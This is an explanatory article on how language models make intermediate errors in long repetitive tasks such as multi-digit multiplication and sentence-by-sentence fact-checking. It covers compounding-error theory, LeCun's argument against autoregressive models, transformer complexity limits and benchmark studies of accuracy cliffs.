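# Intermediate errors in language models on repetitive tasks: dropped inputs, wrong sub-tasks and how they compound

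## Repeated sub-tasks and the errors a model makes on the way

Many tasks that people give language models, such as multiplying two long numbers or checking every sentence of a report against its source, consist of one small operation repeated many times. Each repetition is a sub-task. An intermediate error is a mistake the model makes while working through the sub-tasks, as distinct from the wrong final answer it may cause. The model may solve a sub-task badly, skip one, or do one that nobody set. The last two errors are harder to notice because everything the model did write can be correct.

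### Writing one token at a time

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. This is called autoregressive generation. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, given the prompt and everything it has written so far, then picks one and appends it. If x is the prompt and y₁, y₂, … are the tokens of the answer, each new token comes from the distribution p(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁). The model can't remove a token once it has written it. It can correct a mistake later in the answer, but the mistake remains part of the text it uses to compute every token that follows.

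If a prompt asks only for a product, the model must write the leading digit before it has written any working. With chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes the steps first, so later steps can draw on earlier ones. Reasoning models do this without being asked, because their developers trained them to write long working before the answer. Neither approach gives the model a checklist of sub-tasks, though it may write one itself. In a single stream of text, the model has to choose each sub-task, solve it, and collect the results at the end. Its choice of the next sub-task depends partly on what it wrote for the last one.

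### One multiplication, done wrongly

Take 4738 × 6295. Split each number in the middle, into 47 and 38 and into 62 and 95, and the job becomes four small products and an addition:

4738 × 6295 = (47 × 62) × 10,000 + (47 × 95) × 100 + (38 × 62) × 100 + 38 × 95
= 29,140,000 + 446,500 + 235,600 + 3,610
= 29,825,710

*Guiding Large Language Models with Divide-and-Conquer Program for Discerning Problem Solving* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2024) uses the same split in its tests on long multiplication. Long multiplication is a good test case because the effect of any error on the final answer can be calculated exactly.

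Suppose a model multiplies 4738 by 6295 by splitting each number into two-digit halves, multiplying the halves, and adding the four products with their place values. The correct answer is 29,825,710. If the model skips 47 × 95, it gets 29,379,210. If it swaps the digits of 95 and computes 47 × 59, it gets 29,656,510. If it computes all four products but counts 38 × 62 twice, it gets 30,061,310.

None of these totals looks wrong. All three have eight digits and end in 10, like the correct total, because the last two digits come only from 38 × 95, which is correct every time. They are off by 1.5%, 0.6% and 0.8%. A quick estimate of 4,700 × 6,300 gives 29,610,000, which is closer to the total containing 47 × 59 than to the correct one. Casting out nines, a check based on digit sums, catches the dropped product and the doubled one but misses the swapped digits, since 59 and 95 have the same digit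 sum.

A model can also skip a sub-task when it works with text. Suppose it has to say whether a ten-sentence summary contradicts its source, and it never checks the seventh sentence. If only the seventh sentence is false, the model wrongly declares the summary sound. If a different sentence is false, or none is, the verdict is right even though the check was incomplete. When exactly one sentence is false and the model skips one at random, the verdict is wrong one time in ten. A test that scores only verdicts will therefore pass most incomplete checks, and the user sees a confident sentence either way. In arithmetic, by contrast, skipping a product always makes the total wrong unless that product is zero.

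### Five kinds of intermediate error

Five kinds of error can occur in the multiplication. A wrong sub-task can be altered or repeated, so it has two rows here.

| Kind of error | What the model does | Total |
|---|---|---|
| None | All four products, added correctly | 29,825,710 |
| Missing input | Never takes up the pair 47 and 95 | 29,379,210 |
| Wrong sub-task (altered) | Computes 47 × 59 in place of 47 × 95 | 29,656,510 |
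| Wrong sub-task (repeated) | Adds 38 × 62 a second time | 30,061,310 |
| Right sub-task solved wrongly | Gives 47 × 95 as 4,365 | 29,815,710 |
| Result miscopied | Finds 4,465, then adds it as 4,456 | 29,824,810 |
| Results merged wrongly | Puts one zero after 4,465 instead of two | 29,423,860 |

When the model writes out its working, some of these errors are easier to catch than others. A reader can find a wrong product by redoing the multiplication, a miscopied result by noticing that it appears with two different values, and a bad merge by repeating the addition. An altered sub-task is harder to catch because its line may be correct (47 × 59 is 2,773), so the reader has to check it against the question. A missing input leaves no line, so the reader has to know how many lines there should be.

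*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) measures omission by counting the proof steps a model doesn't respond to. Its benchmark asks models to name the equations that justify each of 3,904 steps in a set of proofs. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, responded to 200 steps, about 5%. Only ten models responded to every step.

Counting the steps in an output can also miss errors. In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open models arithmetic procedures of 5 to 95 steps, with every step spelled out in the prompt. Among outputs that listed exactly the required number of steps, only 36.9% had every step right, and 8.8% contained values for fewer than half of the steps. The models had often copied out the instruction for a step without computing anything.

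When a model doesn't write out its working, different kinds of error all show up as a wrong final number. Models often leave the working out. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had the highest accuracy of the 15 models over the whole benchmark, but it wrote intermediate values in only 15.5% of its outputs. The prompt asked for those values, though it also asked, confusingly, for nothing but the answer. If the correct total is known, the error can sometimes be worked out from the difference. For example, a shortfall of exactly 446,500, which is 47 × 95 × 100, points to the 47 × 95 step. This isn't possible when the answer is only yes or no.

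A partial explanation can be just as hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a news story about the crash of Germanwings Flight 9525 and a three-claim summary of it. The summary states that investigators recovered a video of the final moments, which the prosecutor in the story denies. It also states that the prosecutor asked anyone with more footage to hand it over, and that the co-pilot had a history of severe depression. The model answered that there was no contradiction because the story confirms the video and the depression. Checking the video claim was a correct sub-task, but the model got the result wrong. Its explanation doesn't mention the prosecutor's appeal, so we can't tell whether it skipped that claim or processed it and had nothing to report.

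A model can also reach the right answer through faulty working. Among the ten models that usually showed their steps, Panda and colleagues found that seven gave a correct answer despite a wrong intermediate step in 12% to 20% of examples. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes how this can happen when a model follows a bad path but corrects itself near the end, or when it eliminates multiple-choice options by something close to guessing. Final-answer scores therefore undercount intermediate errors, by an amount that depends on the task.

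### Where the two named errors come from

In the March 2024 version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues write that a model tends to make intermediate errors when a task needs a large number of repetitive sub-tasks, such as "missing some inputs or generating wrong sub-tasks". They add that deceptive material in the input makes this worse. They propose that the cause is entanglement, meaning that under ordinary step-by-step prompting the model divides the task, solves the parts and assembles the results in one stream, so trouble in the solving can disturb the dividing. They compare the model to a careless peer reviewer who complains of missing comparisons that the paper under review already discusses, and who demands tests of components it does not contain. The demand for those tests is a fair human example of an invented sub-task.

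The evidence for these two errors is thin. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Amaro and colleagues for the claim. Their own experiments, which test a method of splitting the task into separate calls, score final answers, using edit distance for products and accuracy and F1 for documents. They offer the two errors as an explanation for the scores. The July 2024 version includes intermediate errors in a rule for when splitting helps, which requires that the task contain many parallel sub-tasks and be one that "is bothered by hallucinations or intermediate errors". The appendix to that version also describes the model "missing important sub-tasks", which in a sentence-by-sentence check is the same as missing an input.

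In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) had a GPT-3 model, code-davinci-002, break problems into smaller ones and solve these in order, with each answer pasted into the next prompt. In one task, the model had to join the last letters of a list of words. The researchers read 20 random failures in each of four settings (lists of 4 or 12 words, with two or four worked examples in the prompt). Those 80 failures contained 88 mistakes, none of them in splitting the lists. The model made 73 of the mistakes while joining letters it already had, and 50 of those 73 were dropped letters. It also picked the wrong last letter six times and made one copying error.

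For example, when joining the last letters of "gratified, contract, fortitude, blew", the model correctly reached "dte" and then "w", but made a merging error and joined them into "dte" instead of "dtew". Skipping "blew" would have produced the same final answer, so a reader can distinguish the two errors only from the written steps.

Zhou and colleagues found a different mix of errors on DROP, a set of reading questions that require counting or arithmetic. Of the 20 failures they examined, 4 came from splitting the question badly or not at all, 13 from solving a sub-question wrongly, and 3 from errors in the dataset's own answers. In one of the 13, the model was asked what percentage of a town's residents belonged to two or more races. It added the figure for "some other race" to the correct 2.18% and gave 5.82%. Zhou and colleagues count this as wrong solving, but it could also be classed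 as a wrong sub-question, because the model correctly computed a figure the question didn't ask for. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, they found that the model could solve almost every problem it had failed once a person wrote the decomposition. Splitting the problem was therefore the hard part of word problems, though it caused no trouble on lists of words. Repetitive tasks are nearly always lists, so their wrong sub-tasks are more likely to come from the model losing its place than from misunderstanding the task.

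These are small samples from a model long out of date. The closest current counterpart is the work of Panda and colleagues, who classify the first wrong step in every output that shows its values as an arithmetic error, a wrong operand, operands in the wrong order, a wrong operation, a skipped step, or a trace that stops early. Skipped steps and early stops correspond to missing inputs, while wrong operands and wrong operations are altered sub-tasks. There is no category for miscopying. A garbled value that matches no other variable counts as an arithmetic error, so the number of arithmetic errors is probably somewhat too high.

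Models differ in how they first go wrong. Qwen3-14B got every step right in 36.7% of examples, made an arithmetic error first in 34.7%, used a wrong operand first in 20.2% and skipped a step first in 4.1%. Sarvam-30B's first error was skipping a step or stopping early in 30.7% of examples and an arithmetic error in 19.4%. In the ten models that usually show their steps, wrong or swapped operands and skipped steps rose from 22.5% of first errors on 5-step procedures to 36.3% on 95-step ones. DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model, had every step right in 95.1% of the outputs examined, but these came from 13 of the 55 datasets, all with the simplest pattern of dependencies. Panda and colleagues tested no commercial frontier model.

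Omission ranks higher among the errors in *seqBench* (2025), a benchmark of sequential tasks with adjustable difficulty, where models fail mostly by leaving out necessary actions or whole runs of them. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* finds that incorrect reasoning more often contains a step that combines many earlier results at once, while correct reasoning spreads the combining out. This is a correlation, and harder problems may require combining more results at once.

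### Parallel and dependent sub-tasks

Two sub-tasks are dependent when one needs the other's result, and parallel otherwise. The four products in 4738 × 6295 are parallel, and so are the ten sentence checks. In Panda and colleagues' procedures, a line such as S₆ = S₅ × S₃ is dependent because it needs the values of S₅ and S₃.

How far a mistake spreads depends on whether later sub-tasks use its result. If the model gets 47 × 95 wrong by 100, the total is off by 10,000, but the other three products are unaffected. In a dependent chain, the wrong value goes into the next step and may affect every later one. Panda and colleagues therefore judge each step against the model's own earlier values, right or wrong, because otherwise one early mistake would count as dozens of errors. An omission can also end a chain early. *Beyond Factual Knowledge* (2026), which tests reasoning with invented rules,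 gives an example in which a fox owns seven "ashen frosts". Being in a certain garden makes the fox starve, starving makes it lose three objects of another sort, and it loses two frosts for each of those objects, which leaves 7 − 3 × 2 = 1. The model stopped after applying the rule that gives the fox seven frosts and answered 7.

Whether sub-tasks are parallel depends partly on how the work is laid out. Zhang and colleagues show 12345 × 67890 both ways. In the parallel layout, the model computes 45 × 90, 123 × 90, 45 × 678 and 123 × 678 separately and adds the results at the end. In the sequential layout, it computes 45 × 90, then 123 × 90 × 100 plus the previous result, and so on, so an error in the first product carries into every later line. In Zhou and colleagues' last-letter task, finding the last letter of each word is parallel work, but their prompt builds the string word by word,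 so a letter lost at the third word is missing from every string after it.

In autoregressive generation, parallel sub-tasks can also influence each other through the text alone. Computing 47 × 62 doesn't require the result of 47 × 95, but a model that works out both in one answer writes the second product with the first already in its context, including its digits, layout and any mistakes.

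## What theory predicts about long answers

The simplest way to predict how often a model gets through a long repetitive task without an error is to assume that it does every step correctly with the same probability p, called the step accuracy. If no step influences the next and the model never repairs a mistake, the sequence accuracy, the probability that all t steps are right, is pᵗ. With p = 0.99, a model gets through 10 steps without an error 90% of the time, 100 steps 37% of the time, and 500 steps less than 1% of the time.

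The horizon length is the number of steps at which this probability, pᵗ, falls below a chosen level s. Setting pᵗ = s and taking logarithms gives t = ln(s)/ln(p), rounded up to a whole step. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) state this as a proposition in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* and use it to explain why long tasks became feasible so quickly.

| Step accuracy p | Horizon at s = 0.5 | Horizon at s = 0.9 |
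|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 14 steps | 3 steps |
| 0.99 | 69 steps | 11 steps |
| 0.999 | 693 steps | 106 steps |
| 0.9999 | 6,932 steps | 1,054 steps |

When p is close to 1, the horizon at s = 0.5 is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, so cutting the error rate tenfold makes the horizon ten times longer. The choice of s matters just as much. A model with p = 0.999 has an even chance of completing 693 steps without an error, but the task can be only 10 steps long if 99 out of 100 runs must be perfect.

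Sequence accuracy is a harsh score for parallel work. A model that checks 100 sentences with p = 0.99 gets 99 of them right on average, but has only a 37% chance of getting all 100 right. Sequence accuracy suits long multiplication better, because one wrong product makes the total wrong.

The formula doesn't require steps to be independent. The chance of an error-free run always equals the chance that the first step is right, times the chance that the second is right after a correct first, and so on. If each of those factors is p, the product over t steps is exactly pᵗ. So self-conditioning, a model's tendency to err more after its own errors, can't shorten the horizon, which ends at the first error, but it can add to the damage afterwards.

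The formula fails when some inputs are harder than others. Suppose a model's per-step accuracy p averages 0.99 because it never errs on half of its inputs and has p = 0.98 on the other half. It completes 69 steps without error in 62% of runs, compared with 50% under the formula, and 693 steps in 50% of runs, compared with 0.1%. A measured curve that stops falling may therefore reflect a mix of easy and hard inputs, even if the model never corrects itself.

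### LeCun's argument against autoregressive models

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used this law in a 2023 debate on whether language models need sensory grounding to understand meaning. A Japanese notes page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* ("Autoregressive LLMs always err"), reproduces LeCun's posts about the argument. Let e be the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which is the same law with p = 1 − e and tokens instead of steps. LeCun concluded that training can shrink e but can't remove the problem, and that a solution would need models that write just as fluently but aren't autoregressive. In *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides for a Harvard lecture, LeCun (2024) called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". LeCun was still calling such models doomed in September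 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

The argument assumes that e is constant and independent from token to token, and that a model which has left the tree never returns to it. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) recounts that LeCun conceded that independence is a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, who asked whether training might pull a model back toward the truth. In the LessWrong discussion *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, one contributor accepts that a model can stray from the kind of text it saw in training but denies that the result must be incoherent or false.

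The meaning of e depends on what counts as a correct answer. Suppose a model writes that 47 × 95 is 4,365, then corrects it to 4,465. If only the final total matters, that answer never left the tree of correct answers, because a correct ending was still available. On this reading, e covers only the mistakes that the model will never repair, so it falls as the model gets better at repairing them. The algebra still holds, but e no longer measures how often the model makes mistakes.

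Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra of LeCun's argument and proposes a rival model to test against it. In the rival model, a run that goes off track can return at any step. If the probability of leaving the track is 0.01 per step and the probability of returning is 0.1, the probability of being on track settles at about 91%, however long the run. LeCun's formula with the same e gives 50% after 69 steps and almost zero after 693. Miranda reports no measurements, so the rival model is a hypothesis about real systems.

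Miranda considers systems that pair a model with a verifier, such as the type-checker of the proof language Lean, which marks a step valid or invalid so that the model can retry. Repetitive tasks often lack such a verifier. A calculator can catch a wrong product but not a sentence the model never checked. A missing input is probably the intermediate error that best fits LeCun's assumption, since it leaves no wrong text for the model to notice later.

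The formula also sets no lower limit on the error rate e, so e can be very small. If a model writes 100,000 tokens on a job and succeeds half the time, the formula implies about one unrecoverable error per 144,000 tokens.

Sinha and colleagues apply the law in the opposite direction from LeCun, working out the step accuracy that a given horizon requires. If the horizon starts at one step and keeps doubling, step accuracy has to rise from 50% to 70.7%, then 84.1%, 91.7% and 95.8%, reaching 99.93% after ten doublings. Each doubling needs a smaller gain than the last, so scores on a single-step benchmark can seem to level off while the length of a feasible task grows exponentially.

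### Time horizons as a test of the argument

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tracks a related quantity called the 50% time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the time people typically take over tasks that a model completes half the time. Sinha and colleagues cite METR's finding that this horizon was doubling every seven months for the leading models. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements with tasks that METR expects to take people far longer than those in the original suite. An earlier version, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more among its 228. The update shows some capabilities still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon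 Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review.

If the chance of completing t steps is pᵗ, where p is the accuracy per step, a large rise in the horizon takes very little extra accuracy. For example, if every minute of human work were one step, raising the horizon from one hour to 24 hours would mean raising step accuracy from 98.85% to 99.95%.

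However, the time a task takes a human is a poor measure of how many steps it has. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking humans 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as those taking 30. If each minute added a step, the 30-minute tasks would be much harder. Fithian concludes that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

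METR's time horizon trend is more robust than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, varied how METR estimates human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. But a systematic error in human times as large as the spread between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

This doesn't change LeCun's algebra, but the forecast that came with it has held up poorly. METR's time horizon has kept growing exponentially even though the leading models still write one token at a time. METR's figures don't distinguish between the two replies to LeCun, because a model that makes errors less often and a model that corrects more of its errors would both finish longer tasks.

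METR's tasks also make errors easier to repair, because a model that writes software can run it, see it fail and fix it. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics because a program can check success there. METR's results were weaker on tasks that call for judgment. Models designed evaluations for its staff, who found none of them useful. Checking a report against its source lies somewhere in between. Each verdict is right or wrong, but a program usually can't check which, so how far METR's trend applies to this task is an open question.

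### What one pass through the network can compute

The compounding law assumes a given step accuracy and doesn't cover which steps a model can do at all. Complexity theorists have studied that question for the transformer, the type of network behind current language models. To produce a token, a transformer passes the text through a fixed number of layers, and in each layer every token can use information from the tokens before it. A model with 80 layers does 80 rounds of this whether the prompt has ten tokens or 100,000. LeCun's slides list this constant amount of computation per token as a weakness of autoregressive models. Recurrent networks, an older design, read one token at a time, so they do more rounds on longer inputs.

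Theorists describe the limit with circuits of logic gates. A circuit's depth is the number of gates that must run one after another on the longest path from input to output. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve when their depth stays constant as the input grows and their number of gates grows no faster than a polynomial in the input length. Each gate can take any number of inputs and switches on when enough of them are on. In the class NC¹, each gate takes only two inputs, but the depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length. For example, combining the items of a list in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on takes 10 rounds for 1,000 items and 20 for a million. Every problem in TC⁰ is also in NC¹.

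Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a fixed-depth transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰ in one pass, even if its internal numbers gain digits slowly as the input grows. Chiang and colleagues proved that with fixed precision it can't solve all of TC⁰. Zhang and colleagues infer from these results that a transformer can answer addition problems directly but not long multiplication, which is among the hardest problems in TC⁰.

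Their own theorem concerns decomposition, in which separate calls divide the task, solve the parts and merge the results:

S(IO) ⊂ TC⁰ ⊆ NC¹ ⊆ S(DaC)

S(IO) is the set of problems that a fixed-precision transformer can solve by answering directly, and S(DaC) is the set it can solve by decomposition.

The proof uses a tree-matching problem. Every node in a small tree and a large tree has one of two colours and at most two children, and the task is to decide whether the small tree matches part of the large one. Earlier work had proved this problem as hard as any in NC¹. The method splits the small tree into its left and right branches, and keeps splitting until only single nodes remain. A single node matches every node of the same colour in the large tree. A merging call then marks a node of the large tree if its colour fits and its two children match the two branches, in either order. Zhang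 and colleagues construct a two-layer transformer that can divide, solve or merge, depending on its prompt.

The extra power comes from calls that depend on the results of other calls, as each level of the tree depends on the one below. A plain list has no such levels. A program that splits a summary into sentences, checks each one and merges the verdicts runs only three stages in sequence, however long the summary is. If each stage took one pass, the total depth would still be constant and the theorem would imply no extra power. Real calls can do more because they write text over many passes, but a single call that writes out its working gets the same benefit. The theorem covers the recursive method, while Zhang and colleagues' document tests use the single-level one.

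Zhang and colleagues argue that a direct answer isn't enough for fact-checking, because someone could describe two trees in prose and ask whether the descriptions agree. Ordinary summaries don't contain puzzles like that. Once a model has judged each of ten sentences, a single OR gate can compute whether any of them contradicts the source.

The proof also has a gap. The theorem is about fixed-precision transformers, but the two-layer construction needs more digits of precision as the trees grow, because it has to distinguish more positions. With the same growing precision, transformers that answer directly reach at most TC⁰, while those that decompose the problem reach NC¹. Decomposition then adds power only if NC¹ is larger than TC⁰, which nobody had proved when the paper appeared.

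Decomposition can't solve any problem that chain of thought can't also solve in principle. Zhang and colleagues prove that S(DaC) ⊆ S(CoT), where S(DaC) is the set of problems that a model can solve by splitting the work into separate calls, and S(CoT) is the set that it can solve by writing out its steps. The inclusion holds because a model can write everything from the separate calls as one long chain of thought. If separate calls do better in an experiment, as they do in Zhang and colleagues' own tests, the reason can't be that they can solve more problems in principle.

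These are existence proofs, and they leave most practical questions open. Zhang and colleagues set the weights of their two-layer transformer by hand, so their proof doesn't establish that training would find such weights, or that an instruction in plain English would make a trained model behave the same way. It also assumes that every pass is exact, so it doesn't show how often a model drops an item.

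The limits on direct answers concern inputs of unlimited length, so they are looser in practice than they seem. A large enough network of fixed depth could multiply any two numbers of up to 20 digits in one pass. The limits also don't apply to reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer.

### How much text comes before each new token

Zhang and colleagues' other argument for separate calls is about length. They define a token's decoding context window as the number of tokens before it, counting both the input and the model's output so far.

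If the input has C tokens and the answer has n, the i-th token of the answer has C + i − 1 tokens before it. The average number of preceding tokens over the answer is C + (n − 1)/2.

Suppose the input is 2,000 tokens and there are 20 sub-tasks, each with a 100-token answer. If the model writes all 20 answers in one stream, n is 2,000 and the average window is 2,000 + 999.5 = 2,999.5 tokens. If it solves each sub-task in a separate call with the full input, n is 100 and the average is 2,000 + 49.5 = 2,049.5. For answers of unequal lengths r₁, r₂, …, the average for separate calls is C + Σrᵢ(rᵢ − 1)/(2Σrᵢ). The paper's proposition has (rᵢ − 1)² in place of rᵢ(rᵢ − 1), which makes the result about half a token too low in this example.

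The saving is 950 tokens, or about a third. The proportion saved shrinks as the input gets longer relative to the answers. With a 20,000-token document, the averages are 20,999.5 and 20,049.5, a difference of less than 5%. When each call needs only its own piece of the input, C shrinks and the saving is larger. For example, the call that computes 47 × 95 doesn't need 38 or 62 in its input.

The calculation leaves out the call that merges the results, which has to read all 20 answers, or 2,000 tokens. It also leaves out the extra input tokens if every call reads the whole input, in which case the model reads 40,000 tokens instead of 2,000.

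The proposition covers only window lengths, so it doesn't prove that shorter windows mean fewer errors. For that link, Zhang and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Yang and Ettinger as evidence that long windows spread intermediate errors. If accuracy depended only on window length, the first answer in a stream would be as accurate as an answer from a separate call, because both have an average window of 2,049.5 tokens. Accuracy would then fall toward the twentieth answer, whose average window is 3,949.5 tokens.

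The window's contents also matter, but the average counts tokens from the source document the same as tokens from the model's own earlier answers, right or wrong. Sinha and colleagues found that step accuracy falls over a long run even when every earlier answer in the context is correct, and falls further when some are wrong. So length does some harm by itself, at least in the models they tested, and earlier errors add to it. A shorter window can also remove useful context. For example, a sentence that begins "He also denied it" may be impossible to check without the sentence before it.

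Splitting the work into separate calls doesn't change the exponent in the compounding law either. All 20 answers still have to be right, which happens 82% of the time with p = 0.99 and 90% with p = 0.995. Unless a program also retries failed calls, splitting helps only by raising p, and the window calculation doesn't show by how much.

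## Experiments that repeat one simple operation

Testing the compounding law requires a task that has one correct answer and repeats the same step an increasing number of times. Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) built three such tasks in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* and found that accuracy falls faster than the law predicts.

### Letters, sums and Pauli strings

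In the simplest task, letter replacement, the model replaces every letter of a string with the next one in an alphabet, and the last letter of the alphabet with the first. With the alphabet A to D, ADBAA becomes BACBB. Each replacement is independent of the others, so the sub-tasks are parallel. The experiments used alphabets of 4, 9, 13 and 26 letters.

In integer addition, the model adds two N-digit numbers. The digits of the sum depend on one another through carries, and a single carry can run through the whole number, as in 9999 + 0001.

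The third task comes from quantum mechanics. The Pauli operators X, Y and Z are 2 × 2 matrices, and I is the identity matrix. Any of them times itself gives I. Multiplying two different operators from X, Y and Z gives the third, times i or −i depending on the order (X × Y = iZ, but Y × X = −iZ). A Pauli string is a row of N operators. To multiply two strings, the model multiplies them position by position and combines the factors of i and −i into one overall factor, the phase. For example, XYZ times YYX gives iZ, I and iY, and since i × i = −1, the answer is −ZIY. Finding each operator in the answer is an independent sub-task, while the phase is a running product that any position can change.

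Hou and colleagues tested the five 2025 models in the table below, without code, calculators or web access. They used 100 problems for most lengths, ten to a prompt, though some Grok 4 runs had 30 or fewer. An answer counted as correct only if every character was right, so the score is the sequence accuracy. Not every model did every task, and the tested combinations of model and task gave 19 curves of accuracy against length.

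| Model | Letters (alphabet of 13) | Addition (digits) | Pauli strings (operators and phase) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 167 | not tested | not tested |
| Grok 4 | 55 | 73 | not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21 | 344 | 89 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 16 | 244 | not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 79 | 32 |

The figures are the lengths at which accuracy falls to 50%. Across all 19 curves, they range from 7 (Gemini 2.5 Flash with a four-letter alphabet) to 344. Each reply contains ten answers, so the repeated work per reply is ten times these lengths.

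Success at one task is a poor guide to success at another. Claude 4 Sonnet's accuracy falls to 50% at 244 digits when it adds numbers, but at only 16 letters when it shifts each letter of a string by one, although shifting a letter is surely no harder than adding two digits with a carry. One likely reason is that a token can hold several letters, so the model has to split up what it normally handles as a unit. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse with smaller alphabets, falling to 50% accuracy at 12 letters with an alphabet of 4 and at 21 with an alphabet of 13. Strings over four letters contain more repeats, which may make it easier for the model to lose its place, but the scores can't confirm this because a skipped letter and a wrongly shifted one both count as a wrong answer.

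The Pauli task is scored with and without the phase. Ignoring the phase raises the length at which Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy falls to 50% only from 89 positions to 104. So most of the failures come from the parallel part of the task, and the running product that determines the phase adds a few more.

### The shape of the fall

When the error rate b per step is small and constant, the compounding law is almost the same as exp(−bN). Hou and colleagues compared this law with ones in which accuracy falls faster, using the quasi-AIC, a measure of fit with a penalty for each extra parameter. They adjusted it because ten problems answered in one reply tend to succeed or fail together. The constant-rate law did worse on all 19 curves, by at least 35 points and in one case by about 1,600. A gap of 10 is usually considered strong evidence against the worse-scoring law.

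Under a constant error rate, the drop from 80% to 20% accuracy would span exactly twice the length at which accuracy reaches 50%. In the measured curves, it spanned only 0.61 to 1.55 times that length. The models stay accurate for a while and then fail over a fairly short range, which Hou and colleagues call an accuracy cliff.

The formula they use for it is

accuracy = exp(−b N a^(N−1))

Here b is the error rate for a single-step task, and a is the factor by which that rate grows with each step added to the task. When a = 1, the formula reduces to the constant-rate law. The fitted values of a lie between 1.003 and 1.10, but even values this close to 1 matter in long tasks because a is raised to the power N − 1. For example, with b = 0.001, a = 1.03 and 100 steps, 1.03⁹⁹ is about 18.7, so the error rate per step is 1.87% instead of 0.1%, and the accuracy is exp(−1.87), or 15.5%.

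| Steps N | Accuracy with a = 1.03 | Accuracy with a = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98.7% | 99.0% |
| 50 | 80.8% | 95.1% |
| 100 | 15.5% | 90.5% |
| 200 | almost 0% | 81.9% |

The two columns are nearly equal at 10 steps, so a short test would not distinguish between the two laws. Accuracy falls to 50% at about 76 steps with a = 1.03 and at 693 steps with a = 1.

Other formulas also fit the data. Hou and colleagues fitted three other two-parameter laws, and one of them, a stretched exponential, exp(−(N/N₀)^γ), scored best on 14 of the 19 curves. Their own formula scored best on three and a logistic curve on two. The gaps between these laws are far smaller than the gap to the constant-rate law. Their estimates of the 50% point agree within 6% on the typical curve and 15% at worst. The 50% lengths are therefore reliable, but the formula is not a reliable way to predict accuracy far beyond the lengths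 tested.

The cliff requires step accuracy to fall as the task gets longer, even when every earlier step was correct. The difficulty of keeping one's place in a longer string could cause that by itself. Hou and colleagues conclude that earlier steps affect the error rate of later ones, meaning that the errors are correlated. But the cliff doesn't prove that mistakes lead to more mistakes, because nothing after the first error affects this score. A mix of easy and hard problems wouldn't explain the cliff either, since it would bend the curve the other way.

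Mistakes can spread in this experiment because the ten problems share a reply, so an error in the third answer is in the context when the model writes the fourth. But this can't explain all the errors. In *AI-rithmetic* (2026), researchers gave models one sum per prompt, with numbers of 1 to 100 digits and 100 prompts for each length. The accuracy of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped well below 100% as the numbers grew, except when Gemini 2.5 Pro was allowed to run code.

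To explain the cliff, Hou and colleagues use a model from the physics of disordered magnets. Each position in the answer is a variable, or spin, that equals +1 if right and −1 if wrong. A field representing the prompt's influence pushes every spin toward +1. A random coupling between each pair of spins makes the two tend to agree or to differ. Without couplings, the model gives the constant-rate law. The researchers computed the chance of an all-correct answer with couplings for up to 19 positions and got a plateau followed by a sharp fall.

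This describes the curves but does not explain the network. The cliff appears because Hou and colleagues assume that the couplings stay equally strong however long the answer gets. They show that it disappears under the usual convention in physics, where couplings weaken as the system grows. The couplings also work in both directions, so a wrong letter near the end could affect one near the start, which is impossible for a language model that writes from left to right. Hou and colleagues say that the mechanism remains open. They also used their law to predict that splitting a long string into separate calls should help, and tested this on the Pauli task.

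### Adding up looked-up numbers

Sinha and colleagues wanted a task so simple that a failure could not come from missing knowledge or a bad plan. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of 100 common five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. In every turn, the model receives one or more words, looks up their numbers and adds them to a running sum. For example, if "drive" is 45, "alone" is −12 and "adult" is 30, and the words arrive one per turn in that order, the correct sums are 45, 33 and 63.

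The researchers tested seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, using one word per turn and no written working. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the chance of an error-free run fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, that would have taken 69 turns. Larger models lasted longer, although the task needs no knowledge beyond the dictionary.

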